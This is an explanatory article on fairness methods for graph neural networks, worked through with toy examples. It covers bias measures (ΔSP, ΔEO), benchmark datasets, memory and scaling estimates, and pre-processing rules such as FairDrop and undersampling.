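# Fairness methods for graph neural networks before, during and after training: how they compare and how far they scale

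## How a graph neural network becomes unfair, and how the gap is measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for connected records, such as the members of a social network or the clients of a bank. It predicts something about a person partly from the people they are connected to. This often improves accuracy, but the predictions can also favour one demographic group over another. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, give the example of lenders that run GNNs on their clients' transaction networks, where researchers have found racial disparities in the rejection rate. A fairness method is meant to narrow such a difference without losing much accuracy. It can change the data before training, the training itself, or the predictions afterwards.

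### From a graph to a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and edges. In a bank's client network, each node is a client, and an edge might join two clients who send each other money. Every node has numerical features, such as the client's savings or number of late payments. Some nodes also have a label, the outcome the bank wants to predict, such as whether the client repaid a loan. Node classification means predicting the missing labels. The sensitive attribute is the protected characteristic, such as gender, race, age or region, that defines the groups being compared.

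A GNN works by message passing: in each round, every node combines its neighbours' representations with its own. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give a general form that amounts to this:

hᵥ = φ( xᵥ , ⨁ ψ(xᵥ, xᵤ) ), where u runs over all neighbours of v

Here xᵥ is the node's current representation, which starts as its features. The function ψ turns each neighbour into a message, ⨁ merges the messages by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and φ produces the new representation hᵥ. Both ψ and φ are usually small neural networks with learned weights. After two rounds, or layers, a node's representation also depends on the neighbours of its neighbours.

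The graph convolutional network (GCN) weights each neighbour's message using the graph's structure, while the graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights. Most fairness methods build on a GNN of this kind, called the backbone.

### What one round of averaging does

In a small example, a bank has eight clients, four from region A and four from region B. The only feature is a savings score from 0 to 10, so the model isn't given the region. The A clients form a ring, the B clients form another, and a single edge joins A4 to B4. In its simplest form, one round of message passing replaces each client's score with the mean of that score and the neighbours' scores.

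| Client | Neighbours | Savings score | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A4 | 8 | 5.67 |
| A2 | A1, A3 | 3 | 6.00 |
| A3 | A2, A4 | 7 | 5.33 |
| A4 | A1, A3, B4 | 6 | 6.25 |
| B1 | B2, B4 | 2 | 4.33 |
| B2 | B1, B3 | 7 | 4.00 |
| B3 | B2, B4 | 3 | 4.67 |
| B4 | B1, B3, A4 | 4 | 3.75 |

Before the round, a single cut-off on the score can correctly predict the region of at most six of the eight clients, because A2 is poor and B2 is rich. After the round, every A client scores above 5 and every B client scores below 5, so a cut-off of 5 predicts all eight correctly.

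The regional averages have moved closer together, from 6 and 4 to 5.81 and 4.19. But the scores within each region have bunched up far more, with their standard deviation falling from 1.87 to 0.35. As a result, the distance between the regional averages rose from about 1.1 to 4.7 standard deviations.

The edges decide this outcome. Join the same clients in four pairs instead (A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and so on) and every average comes to exactly 5, which reveals nothing about region. The relevant property of the graph is its homophily, the share of edges that join nodes with the same value of an attribute. Homophily for region is 8/9, or 0.89, in the ring graph and zero in the paired one. (Some authors, among them Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, compute the share for each node and then average over nodes, which gives 0.92 for the rings.)

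Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) worked out in *FMP* when the effect occurs, using random graphs with two groups whose features follow bell curves of equal spread. If a node averages over k roughly independent values, the variance within its group falls by a factor of about k. Neighbours from the other group multiply the distance between the group means by some factor r below 1. The squared distance relative to the variance is therefore multiplied by r²k, and message passing makes the groups easier to tell apart when r²k exceeds 1. In the ring graph, r is 0.81 and k averages 3.25, so r²k is about 2.1.

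When homophily is low, r is close to zero, so averaging does not always make matters worse, contrary to common belief. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that the condition is easier to meet in larger and denser graphs. The claim about size assumes that edge density stays fixed as the graph grows, so that each person gains neighbours. Real social networks tend to become less dense as they grow, so the number of connections per person is a better warning sign than the number of people.

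*FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a second proof with a similar conclusion. It uses a function that scores how strongly a node's features suggest each group. If the function already favours the true group on average, and neighbours tend to come from the same group, then adding the neighbours' average features to the node's own widens the true group's average margin. The proof doesn't cover the spread of that margin, so it is less informative than the r²k condition about how often a guesser would be right.

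### Why deleting the sensitive column is not enough

A graph neural network can expose the sensitive attribute even when it is left out of the features, as one round of averaging did with the region in the toy example. Chen and colleagues explain that both the edges and the remaining features can encode the attribute, and that spreading the features over the edges can strengthen their correlation with it.

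Neighbours' features together can reveal a client's region more reliably than the client's own feature. Suppose a yes-or-no feature, such as holding a certain type of account, matches a client's region 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of edges stay within a region, a neighbour's feature matches the client's region 59 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40). With 25 neighbours whose features vary independently, the majority matches the client's region about 82 per cent of the time. With two regions of equal size and a homophily of one half, the neighbours would give no clue.

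Published tests support this. *MAPPING* (2024) cites earlier work on the FairVGNN method, in which correlations with the sensitive attribute remained after masking once the features had spread through the graph. It adds that an outsider could use these correlations to infer the attribute. *Unveiling the Role of Message Passing in Dual-Privacy Preservation on GNNs* (2023) treats the same effect as a privacy leak and gives a small example network in which a user's gender becomes easier to predict after message passing. A bank that deletes the sensitive column everywhere also can't check its own decisions for a gap between groups.

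### Measuring the gap: ΔSP and ΔEO

Being able to guess someone's group is not yet unequal treatment. For that, the field relies mostly on two measures of the decisions themselves. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true label and S for the sensitive attribute, each either 0 or 1. Dong and colleagues define the statistical parity gap as

ΔSP = | P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) |

and the equal opportunity gap as

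ΔEO = | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1) |.

ΔSP is the difference between groups in how often they receive the positive prediction, which is usually the favourable one. ΔEO is the same difference, measured only among people whose true label is positive. Both are ideally zero, and many papers multiply them by 100.

Suppose the bank approves every client with a score above 5, and only the four clients whose own savings exceed 5 would repay.

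| Client | Would repay | Approved on own score | Approved on averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | yes | yes |
| A2 | no | no | yes |
| A3 | yes | yes | yes |
| A4 | yes | yes | yes |
| B1 | no | no | no |
| B2 | yes | yes | no |
| B3 | no | no | no |
| B4 | no | no | no |

When the bank uses each client's own score, three of four A clients and one of four B clients get a loan, so ΔSP = |3/4 − 1/4| = 0.5. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, so ΔEO = |3/3 − 1/1| = 0. When it uses the averaged scores, the bank approves everyone in region A and nobody in region B, so ΔSP rises to |4/4 − 0/4| = 1 and ΔEO to |3/3 − 0/1| = 1. The bank still makes four loans, but one has moved from B2, who has poorer neighbours, to A2, who has richer ones. The example is deliberately harsh, since a trained GNN can learn to give a client's own features more weight, and in real data the neighbours often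 carry useful information about the label.

The first column of decisions also shows how the two measures can disagree. Those predictions are perfect, so ΔEO is 0, but ΔSP is 0.5 because the regions repay at different rates. Someone who regards that difference as legitimate will prefer ΔEO. But ΔEO is calculated from the recorded labels as if they were correct, so anyone who suspects that past discrimination shaped the repayment records will distrust it.

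On real data, a model's predictions can differ between groups much more than the labels do. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, built a graph of people from the YAGO knowledge base. The label separates people in politics, government, education and academia from people in arts and entertainment, and the groups are Western and non-Western nationals. By the paper's counts, 48.6 per cent of the labelled Western nationals and 46.5 per cent of the others have the positive label, a gap of about two points. With a GCN that used no fairness method, the gap in positive predictions was 24 points. Homophily for nationality in this graph is 0.87. The benchmark included no model that ignores the edges, so its results don't show how much of the gap comes from message passing and how much from the features.

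A low ΔSP is not always a good result, because a model that predicts the same class for everyone has a ΔSP of zero. In Sasaki's Wikidata graph, 77 per cent of the labelled men and 21 per cent of the labelled women are politicians, yet the GCN without a fairness method had a gap of only two percentage points. Its accuracy was 67.1 per cent, slightly above the roughly 66.8 per cent it would have reached by predicting that everyone was a politician.

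ΔEO is also calculated from fewer people than the size of a graph suggests. The larger version of the social network Pokec-n has 66,569 nodes, but only 521 of them belong to the group coded 1 and have a positive label. One fifth of the nodes go into the test set, so it contains about 104 such people. Changing the prediction for one of them moves the group's true positive rate by about one percentage point.

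Names and symbols vary between papers. Statistical parity is also called demographic parity, written ΔDP, and Sasaki writes ΔEop for the equal opportunity gap. Some papers also use the same symbol for different measures. *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) uses ΔEO for equalized odds, a stricter measure that takes the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, so its figures are not comparable with the ΔEO defined above. With more than two groups, several papers report the difference between the highest and lowest group rates.

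Both measures assess group fairness. Individual fairness means that similar people receive similar predictions, and it requires a measure of similarity instead of a sensitive attribute. Luo and colleagues also distinguish structural fairness, which concerns people with few connections, for whom GNNs tend to predict less well. The methods compared in the following sections mainly address group fairness in node classification.

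### Three places to intervene

A bank that finds a gap in its loan decisions can act before, during or after training, and the choice depends largely on what its staff can change.

Pre-processing changes the edges, the features or the choice of training nodes before the model trains. For example, the bank's data team might remove some of the edges within each region and pass the new graph to colleagues who train the model as usual. The team needs access to the data and normally needs the sensitive attribute while it edits, but nobody needs the attribute afterwards except to measure the result. Changing edges or features can also remove useful information. The paired version of the toy graph hides the region completely, but it also gives all eight clients the same score, so the bank can no longer tell who will repay.

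In-processing changes the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the weights on examples, or the architecture. The bank could add a penalty that grows with the gap, which might push the model to rely less on neighbours. In-processing requires the training code and usually the sensitive attribute of at least some training nodes. Many of the resulting models can score a new applicant without knowing the applicant's group. However, the message-passing scheme of Jiang and colleagues uses group membership in the aggregation step, as does *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026), which shifts every node's representation by the difference between the overall mean and the mean of its group. To use either method, the bank would have to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision.

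Post-processing changes a trained model's scores or decisions without changing the model itself. It suits a bank that bought its model from a vendor and sees only the outputs. A simple version sets a separate cut-off for each region, but the bank then needs to know every applicant's region when it decides, and the law may forbid it to use that information. A cut-off also cannot restore information that the model has already lost. If the bank approves the applicants with the two highest averaged scores in each region, ΔSP falls to zero, but three of the four approved borrowers (A2, B1 and B3) will not repay.

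Papers classify some methods differently. The best-known case is FairDrop, which removes edges at random but is more likely to remove those within a group. Spinelli and colleagues call it a preprocessing technique, and both Chen and colleagues and Sasaki classify it the same way. But it draws a new version of the graph in every epoch, or pass of training, so it has to run inside the training loop. Kariotakis and Konar cite it among preprocessing approaches in their introduction, but later group it with methods that change how information travels along edges.

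Sasaki classifies FairGNN, which trains a GNN against an adversary that tries to guess the sensitive attribute, as in-processing. Chen and colleagues' overview table marks it as post-processing, which they define as removing bias from the learned representations. FairSIN can be pre-processing or in-processing, because Yang and colleagues offer two variants that alter edge weights or features before training and a full version that learns its corrections together with the GNN. For someone choosing a method, the label matters less than which part of the system has to change and who must know the sensitive attribute at that point.

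### The usual test data

Most experiments in the field use the same few graphs. The table draws on descriptions by Sasaki and by Dong and colleagues. Where both give an edge count, Dong and colleagues' count is listed first.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Label | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 24,970 | high or low credit risk | gender |
| Credit | 30,000 | 200,526 / 304,754 | default on card payment | age |
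| Recidivism (also called Bail) | 18,876 | 403,977 / 642,616 | whether a defendant should get bail | race |
| Small Pokec-z | 7,659 | 48,759 | working field | region |
| Small Pokec-n | 6,185 | 36,827 | working field | region |
| Large Pokec-z | 67,796 | 882,765 / 1,303,712 | working field | region |
| Large Pokec-n | 66,569 | 729,129 / 1,100,663 | working field | region |
| AMiner-S | 39,424 | 52,460 | main research field | continent of employer |
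| AMiner-L | 129,726 | 591,039 | main research field | continent of employer |
| YAGO | 127,752 | 349,942 | public life and academia, or arts | Western or other nationality |
| DBpedia | 152,035 | 426,851 | public life and academia, or arts | Western or other nationality |
| Wikidata | 1,108,347 | 4,857,725 | politician or not | gender |

The edges in Pokec, a Slovak social network, are real ties between users. Edges in AMiner link coauthors of papers, and those in the three knowledge graphs represent relationships such as parent and child. But researchers created the edges in German, Credit and Recidivism by joining people with similar records, which is one of several faults that affect how far results on these three graphs generalize.

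The two edge counts for the same dataset differ by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6. Counting every edge in both directions would double the number, so that alone does not explain the difference.

The sources also conflict on homophily, on which the whole mechanism depends. Jiang and colleagues report that about 95 per cent of edges in Pokec-n and Pokec-z join users from the same region. Sasaki reports homophily of between 0.46 and 0.59 for region on the four Pokec graphs, and 0.95 or 0.96 for the label. The figures would nearly agree if one paper had swapped region and label. Friends are more likely to share a region than a line of work, so the 95 per cent figure for region is more plausible. Anyone who uses Pokec can check their own copy by counting the edges that join users from the same region.

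## Estimating whether a method will fit in memory

The graphs in the table above range from 1,000 nodes to more than a million, and a fairness method that runs easily on the smallest may run out of memory on the largest. *GriNNder* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 76 GNN papers from three major 2024 conferences, and 13 of the 34 that trained on the full graph reported running out of memory. Anyone who knows the size of their graph can predict many of these failures before installing anything.

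### What ordinary training stores

Each step of full-batch training processes the whole graph, while each step of mini-batch training processes only a sample or part of it. A step runs the network forward to get predictions, then backward to work out how to change the weights. The software keeps each layer's outputs, or activations, from the forward pass because the backward pass needs them (*Low-Memory Neural Network Training*, 2019). The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight or activation would affect the loss.

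An optimiser then uses the gradients to update the weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, which *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) lists as the first- and second-moment estimates. Training with Adam therefore stores four numbers in memory per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and the two averages.

The total depends on the number of nodes n, edges m, features per node f and layers L, and on the width d, the number of entries in a node's representation inside the network. Each entry normally takes 4 bytes. The table shows the calculation for a GNN with two layers of width 128.

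| What training stores | Entries | Large Pokec-z | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge list, both directions | 4m | 0.02 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Features | n × f | 0.08 GB | 1.84 GB |
| Activations | L × n × d | 0.07 GB | 1.13 GB |
| Gradients of the activations | up to L × n × d | 0.07 GB | 1.13 GB |
| Weights, their gradients and Adam's averages | 4 × (f × d + (L − 1) × d²) | 0.001 GB | 0.001 GB |
| Messages in one layer, if the software stores them | 2m × d | 1.3 GB | 5.0 GB |
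| Total | | 1.6 GB | 9.2 GB |

These are calculations from Sasaki's node, edge and feature counts, not measurements. They assume that the edge count includes each edge once. If it already includes both directions, the two edge rows should be half as large. A gigabyte here means a billion bytes.

Unlike the weights of many other neural networks, those of a graph neural network take up almost no memory, because all nodes share them. According to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), the optimiser's data dominate memory when the batch and inputs are small, and activations dominate when they are large. In full-batch training, the batch is the entire graph. *Module-Aware Optimization for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test with about 1.2 million nodes and a width of 512, in which the optimisers' data took up a few megabytes at most, while peak memory reached 28.2 GB.

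One set of activations in that test takes about 2.5 GB, so the peak equalled about eleven sets. Each layer performs several operations, such as multiplication by the weights, normalisation and a nonlinear function, and standard software can save the result of each. The totals in the table are therefore minimums. In Sasaki's tests, a plain GCN used 5.2 GB on large Pokec-z and 33.5 GB on Wikidata, between three and four times the calculated totals, although the widths may have differed from 128. Allowing for four times the calculated total is sensible.

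### Messages can take more memory than nodes

The largest item in both columns can sometimes be avoided. The popular library PyTorch Geometric normally copies the sending node's features onto every edge, computes a message there and adds up the messages at the receiving node. The copies use memory in proportion to the number of edges. The library's documentation page *Memory-Efficient Aggregations* explains how to avoid them by treating the whole step as multiplication by a sparse matrix, which stores only the edges that exist. As a rule of thumb, this works if a message depends neither on the receiving node's features nor on multi-dimensional edge features.

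A GCN meets that condition. A graph attention network generally doesn't, because it computes each edge's weight from the nodes at both ends. Fairness methods that learn a weight for each edge by comparing the two people it joins generally don't either.

The difference is greatest on dense graphs. In *Morphling*, Anubhab and Nasre (2025) trained a three-layer GCN of width 32 on a Reddit graph with 232,965 nodes and about 115 million edges. One set of messages takes 14.7 GB, while one set of node activations takes 0.03 GB. PyTorch Geometric used 48.1 GB of main memory, and their own system, which adds each message to its destination without storing it, used 4.4 GB. On a citation graph with about seven edges per node, PyTorch Geometric used 1.1 GB and their system used 0.6 GB. If a plain GNN runs out of memory on a dense graph, the sparse format is worth trying before concluding that the fairness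 method is the cause.

### What the fairness method adds

A fairness method needs more memory and time than ordinary training alone. The most useful thing to find out is how these extra requirements grow with the size of the graph.

Some methods multiply the memory a plain GNN needs by a roughly constant factor, because they train a second model or process a second copy of the graph. NIFTY, for example, also runs the GNN on a version of the data with altered sensitive attributes. This should need up to twice the memory, and in Sasaki's tests with a GCN it needed at most 1.7 times as much. If the plain GNN uses less than half of the available memory, a method of this kind will probably fit.

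Other additions, such as FairProp's shift to equalise the group means, grow linearly with the number of nodes or edges. According to Kariotakis and Konar, this step takes time proportional to n × d and memory proportional to K × d, where K is the number of groups. With two groups and a width of 128, the means take about one kilobyte, whatever the size of the graph. The step also takes less time than a round of message passing, which takes time proportional to (m + n) × d.

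Quadratic methods store or compute something for every pair of nodes. One example is *EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which is designed to remove bias from a graph before training. It can add edges as well as delete them, so it adjusts an entry for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge.

A full eigendecomposition, which finds all the characteristic directions of an n-by-n matrix, takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². A paper can include an eigendecomposition that its method never computes, as the EDITS paper does in a proof. A method that needs only the few leading directions can find them with much less time and memory by repeatedly multiplying with the sparse matrix.

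How quickly a method's running time grows with the number of nodes matters more than its speed on a small graph. Wikidata has about 37 times as many nodes as Credit. A step that takes one minute on Credit would take about 37 minutes on Wikidata if its running time is linear in the number of nodes, 23 hours if it is quadratic, and 35 days if it is cubic.

### The cost of one entry per pair

A dense matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes takes 4 × n² bytes, however few edges the graph has. If the method also trains the matrix with Adam, it must store a gradient and two running averages for each entry, which raises the total to 16 × n² bytes. The running averages, which take up negligible memory in an ordinary GNN, then account for half the total.

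| Graph | Nodes | Edge list | One dense matrix | Matrix, gradient and Adam's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Pokec-z | 7,659 | 0.001 GB | 0.23 GB | 0.94 GB |
| Credit | 30,000 | 0.005 GB | 3.6 GB | 14.4 GB |
| Large Pokec-z | 67,796 | 0.02 GB | 18.4 GB | 73.5 GB |
| Wikidata | 1,108,347 | 0.08 GB | 4.9 TB | 19.7 TB |

These figures are also calculations from the node and edge counts. Success on small Pokec-z is weak evidence that a method will scale, because the large version has about nine times as many nodes and a dense matrix therefore takes 78 times as much memory. Training that matrix with Adam would take about 74 GB, nearly filling an 80 GB GPU before the GNN itself had stored anything. On Wikidata, even a single dense matrix would be too large to fit in memory, although the edge list takes less than 0.1 GB.

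EDITS uses the RMSprop optimiser, which in its basic form keeps one running average per entry instead of two. That lowers the figure for large Pokec-z to 55 GB. But the loss also compares the new matrix with the original, and a dense copy of the original would bring the total back to 74 GB.

Two sets of tests suggest that real runs need more memory than this. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues used an A100 GPU, which has at least 40 GB. EDITS ran on Credit but ran out of memory on AMiner-S, where four dense matrices take only 25 GB. *NAFS* (2022) reports that a graph auto-encoder, a model that learns to reconstruct a graph's edges and in its standard form scores every pair of nodes, ran out of memory on a 24 GB GPU. The test used an artificial graph with 30,000 nodes and only about 45,000 edges. A single dense matrix for that many nodes takes 3.6 GB, so the run must have needed the equivalent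 of more than six.

A paper's equations may include an n-by-n matrix that its program never stores. Kariotakis and Konar write FairProp's shift as multiplication by such a matrix, which would take 18.4 GB on large Pokec-z, but their program instead computes the group means and adjusts each row directly.

Memory use also depends on which pairs a method compares. One common measure of individual fairness adds up the differences between the predictions for every two people, weighted by how similar the people are. If the similarity table is sparse, the program can skip the pairs with a weight of zero. Other penalties may apply only to people whose label and group are both known. Large Pokec-z has 6,728 such users out of 67,796, and a dense matrix for them takes 0.18 GB, about a hundredth of the full one. Readers can usually find the size of each matrix in the code for the loss function.

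### Three limits that fail in different ways

GPU memory is usually the first limit. Sasaki used a 48 GB card, and Anubhab and Nasre used 40 GB cards. Every epoch of full-batch training repeats much the same work, so a run that exceeds the limit normally stops with an explicit error in the first epoch. A one-epoch trial at the largest width in the later search is therefore a quick way to test whether a method will fit.

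Main memory is the computer's ordinary memory and is often several times larger than GPU memory. It matters most for methods that edit the graph on the main processor before training. When it runs out, the program may report an error, the operating system may end it without a useful message, or the machine may start using its disk as memory and become extremely slow. Anubhab and Nasre's machines had 192 GB, and PyTorch Geometric exceeded that on a graph of Amazon products with 264 million edges. Splitting a large graph into parts to save GPU memory can also exhaust main memory. Song and colleagues found that the standard splitting program often needs more main memory than the machine has.

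A job that takes too long gives no error and continues until someone stops it, as happened to the method BIND after 24 hours on most of Sasaki's graphs. A method can use little memory and still be slow. *Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering* (2023) describes one whose running time grows linearly with that of a single graph filter, which spreads values along the edges. But training can require a few thousand filter runs, and finding the right network depth means repeating the training several times. On the small citation graph Citeseer, one filter run took under 20 milliseconds and the whole procedure took several minutes. The paper concludes that the method is poorly suited to graphs with millions of nodes.

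Multiplying the time for one epoch by the number of epochs, the number of settings to try and the number of repeated runs per setting gives an estimate of the total running time. If each training run takes 15 minutes, 20 settings with five repeats each would take 25 hours. Any preparation that depends on the settings has to be repeated when they change, so the estimate must include that time too.

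### What can be traded for memory

Sparse storage is the best option where it applies, because it leaves the results essentially unchanged. It suits methods that only delete or reweight existing edges. For a method that considers every possible new edge, it helps only if someone first restricts the candidates. With 50 candidate partners per person, the trainable entries for large Pokec-z would take about 0.05 GB with Adam instead of 74 GB. But restricting the candidates changes the method, so the published results for the original no longer apply to it.

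Lower precision stores each entry in 2 bytes instead of 4, which halves the memory but introduces rounding errors. For a dense matrix, this raises the maximum number of nodes by only 41 per cent. A 48 GB card can hold the matrix for at most 54,800 nodes at 16 bytes per pair, and 77,500 at 8 bytes. Doubling the card's memory would have the same effect.

Recomputing activations saves memory but takes more time. *MONET* (2026) describes the usual technique, activation checkpointing, which saves some activations and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. This is harder with graphs because, when the software splits one into parts, each part also needs the activations of neighbours in other parts. Song and colleagues found that saving a separate copy for each part stores about eight times as much data on large graphs. Their system saves each activation once and gathers the neighbours again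 when it needs them.

Narrower hidden layers shrink activations and messages in proportion to the width, but they can also reduce accuracy. On Wikidata, Sasaki's methods often couldn't use the larger widths. If one method fits only at width 16 and another runs at width 128, comparing them partly measures the effect of width. Reducing the width or recomputing activations won't shrink a dense matrix that the method trains, because its size depends only on the number of nodes.

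Moving data to main memory or disk gives more room but is slower. Song and colleagues keep activations and gradients on a solid-state drive, and they note that modern drives hold several terabytes and can transfer more than 10 GB per second. A single dense matrix for Wikidata might fit on such a drive, but reading it once at 10 GB per second would take about eight minutes. EDITS runs for 500 epochs on most of its datasets, so reading the matrix once per epoch would take nearly three days, not counting calculation or writing back to the disk.

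## Changing the data by simple rules before training

The fairness methods that need the least computation delete the sensitive column, leave out some training examples or drop some edges. They require no optimisation or dense matrix. Each rule takes one pass over the nodes or edges, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

### Deleting the sensitive column

Merchant and Castillo (2023), in *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, call a model "Unaware" if it trains without the sensitive column. They compared it with a model that keeps the column, using GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN as backbones. Penn94 is a Facebook friendship network whose label is graduation year and whose sensitive attribute is gender. Each entry below gives ΔSP in percentage points with the column and then without it, averaged over five runs.

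| Graph | Homophily | GCN | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.81 | 5.2 → 2.9 | 4.5 → 5.0 | 8.6 → 1.5 |
| Credit | 0.96 | 2.5 → 6.2 | 4.5 → 3.9 | 2.0 → 0.7 |
| Penn94 | 0.52 | 1.9 → 1.8 | 3.8 → 3.9 | 1.5 → 1.1 |
| Large Pokec-z | 0.95 | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.1 |

ΔSP fell in nine of the twelve cases and ΔEO in seven. That is a good result for a method that requires no extra computation, and Merchant and Castillo note that earlier studies left it out of their comparisons. Several of the changes are small, though, and the averages have no measure of spread.

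The worst result was on Credit with a GCN, where ΔSP more than doubled. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, also fell from 0.72 to 0.68. This may be because a model given a client's age can learn to treat the same bill differently for younger and older people. Without the age column, it has to apply one rule to everybody, and any feature that differs by age then affects the groups unequally.

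Deletion should fail when the remaining features and the edges still reveal the group, as in the earlier examples. Anyone can check this beforehand by training a small classifier to guess the group from each person's remaining features and the average of the neighbours' features. If it guesses well, the GNN can recover the group too. High homophily alone does not settle the matter, since the gap on large Pokec-z fell with all three backbones. (The figure of 0.95 for region on that graph also supports Jiang and colleagues against Sasaki in the disagreement described earlier.)

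### Undersampling the training nodes

If one group has the positive label more often in the training data, a model can improve its accuracy by using group membership to predict the label. Undersampling removes that advantage by leaving out examples until the groups have the same share of positive labels. *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) also starts from differences in distribution between demographic groups.

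In the eight-client bank, three of the four A clients would repay, but only one of the four B clients would. The strictest rule keeps equal numbers of each combination of region and label, which here leaves A2, B2, one other A client and one other B client. Half of the clients kept in each region would repay, but only four training examples remain.

The smallest combination determines how much data this rule keeps. Sasaki counts 30,000 people in Credit but only 730 in the smaller age group with a negative label, so the rule keeps 4 × 730 = 2,920 people, or 10 per cent. It keeps 16 per cent of the labelled people in Wikidata and 71 per cent in small Pokec-z. If the smallest combination had 20 people, the rule would keep 80 training examples however large the graph was.

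A gentler rule equalises the groups' shares of positive labels without making every combination of group and label the same size. On Credit, 78.4 per cent of the larger group and 72.8 per cent of the smaller have the positive label. Leaving out 191 negative examples from the smaller group makes the shares equal and keeps more than 99 per cent of the data. On Wikidata, where gender and label are closely related, the same approach removes 11,343 women who are not politicians, which is 13 per cent of the labelled people but 72 per cent of the women. The gentler rule also changes the overall share of positive labels less than the strict rule does. The strict rule sets that share to one half, so the model's scores no longer match real frequencies and the usual cut-off may need adjusting.

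The people left out by undersampling can stay in the graph. Their labels then no longer count in the loss, but their features still reach their neighbours through message passing. This preserves useful information but leaves the homophily unchanged, so undersampling should do little where the gap comes mainly from the edges. It also hardly reduces the computation needed for full-batch training, though mini-batch training needs less because each epoch covers fewer training nodes.

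### FairDrop's rule

FairDrop (Spinelli et al., 2021) changes the edges instead. It keeps each edge between people of the same group with probability ½ − δ and each edge between groups with probability ½ + δ, where δ lies between 0 and ½. At δ = 0, it drops half of all edges regardless of group, and at δ = ½, it removes every same-group edge and keeps all the others.

Suppose a graph has 100 edges, of which 80 join people of the same group. With δ = 0.25, the method keeps on average 80 × 0.25 = 20 same-group edges and 20 × 0.75 = 15 others. About 35 edges remain, and homophily falls from 80 per cent to 20/35, or 57 per cent. The table gives the results for other settings.

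| δ | Same-group edges kept | Cross-group edges kept | Total | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 12 | 44 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% |

FairDrop brings homophily to 50 per cent when δ equals the original homophily minus one half, so a graph with 80 per cent homophily needs δ = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a larger δ, most neighbours come from the other group, which can reveal a person's own group just as well. A graph that starts at 50 per cent drops to 25 per cent with δ = 0.25, so on graphs with low homophily FairDrop can create the pattern it is meant to remove.

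A 50 per cent share of same-group edges is the right target only if the groups have about equally many connections. Otherwise, even random mixing produces a share above 50 per cent. The assortativity coefficient, which Chen and colleagues include among their measures of graph fairness, corrects for this by subtracting the share of same-group edges expected by chance. A coefficient near zero is therefore a better target for unequal groups.

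FairDrop redraws the graph in every epoch, so it removes no edge permanently. Over 200 epochs with δ = 0.25, training uses a given same-group edge about 50 times and a given cross-group edge about 150 times. Someone who needs true pre-processing could save a single draw and train only on that, but training would then never use about 65 of the 100 edges in the example. Spinelli and colleagues did not test that version.

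They describe dropping edges only as part of training. If the model uses the full graph to make predictions, as is usual with edge dropout, it doesn't need to know an applicant's group at prediction time. But the full graph also has its original homophily, so the method then depends on the model having learned to rely less on same-group neighbours.

### What FairDrop costs

A program can apply the rule by going through the list of existing edges, comparing the groups of the two nodes each edge joins and drawing a random number. It doesn't need to build the n-by-n mask in the original paper's formula. On large Pokec-z this takes about a million comparisons per epoch. Message passing then needs less computation and memory because the graph has fewer edges. If 95 per cent of the edges join people of the same region, δ = 0.25 keeps 27.5 per cent of all edges, and the memory for messages falls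 from the 1.3 GB calculated earlier for this graph to about 0.4 GB. The memory for features and activations stays the same, because every node remains.

Spinelli and colleagues trained a GCN on the citation graph Cora in 2 seconds with FairDrop. FairAdj, a method that learns which edges to change, took 16 or 41 seconds depending on its settings. In Sasaki's much larger tests, both FairDrop and undersampling finished on all nine graphs, including Wikidata.

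Dropping edges also loses information, which is a less visible drawback. Same-group neighbours often share a label too, and in YAGO 97 per cent of edges join people with the same label, so most of the edges that FairDrop removes there would have helped the prediction. The loss is greatest in sparse graphs. With δ = 0.25, a person with three connections, all within the group, has no neighbours in 42 per cent of epochs (0.75³), compared with 0.3 per cent for someone with 20 such connections.

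Denser graphs have the opposite problem. Large Pokec-z has about 26 neighbours per person, so r²k from the first section is roughly 21 if the two regions are treated as equal in size. FairDrop with δ = 0.25 lowers it to about 4, still well above the threshold of 1. Setting δ = 0.4 lowers it to about 0.5 but leaves only 14 per cent of the edges in each epoch.

### The original experiments

Spinelli and colleagues mainly tested link prediction, in which a model guesses whether two nodes have an edge, and did not test node classification. They used three citation graphs and treated each paper's subject as its sensitive attribute. They trained a two-layer GCN or GAT for 200 epochs with δ = 0.25 and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model predicted a link within a subject and how often it predicted one between subjects.

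| Graph and backbone | All edges | Random half dropped | FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 53.5 | 56.4 | 52.9 |
| Cora, GAT | 54.9 | 53.7 | 48.9 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 42.6 | 44.9 | 42.6 |
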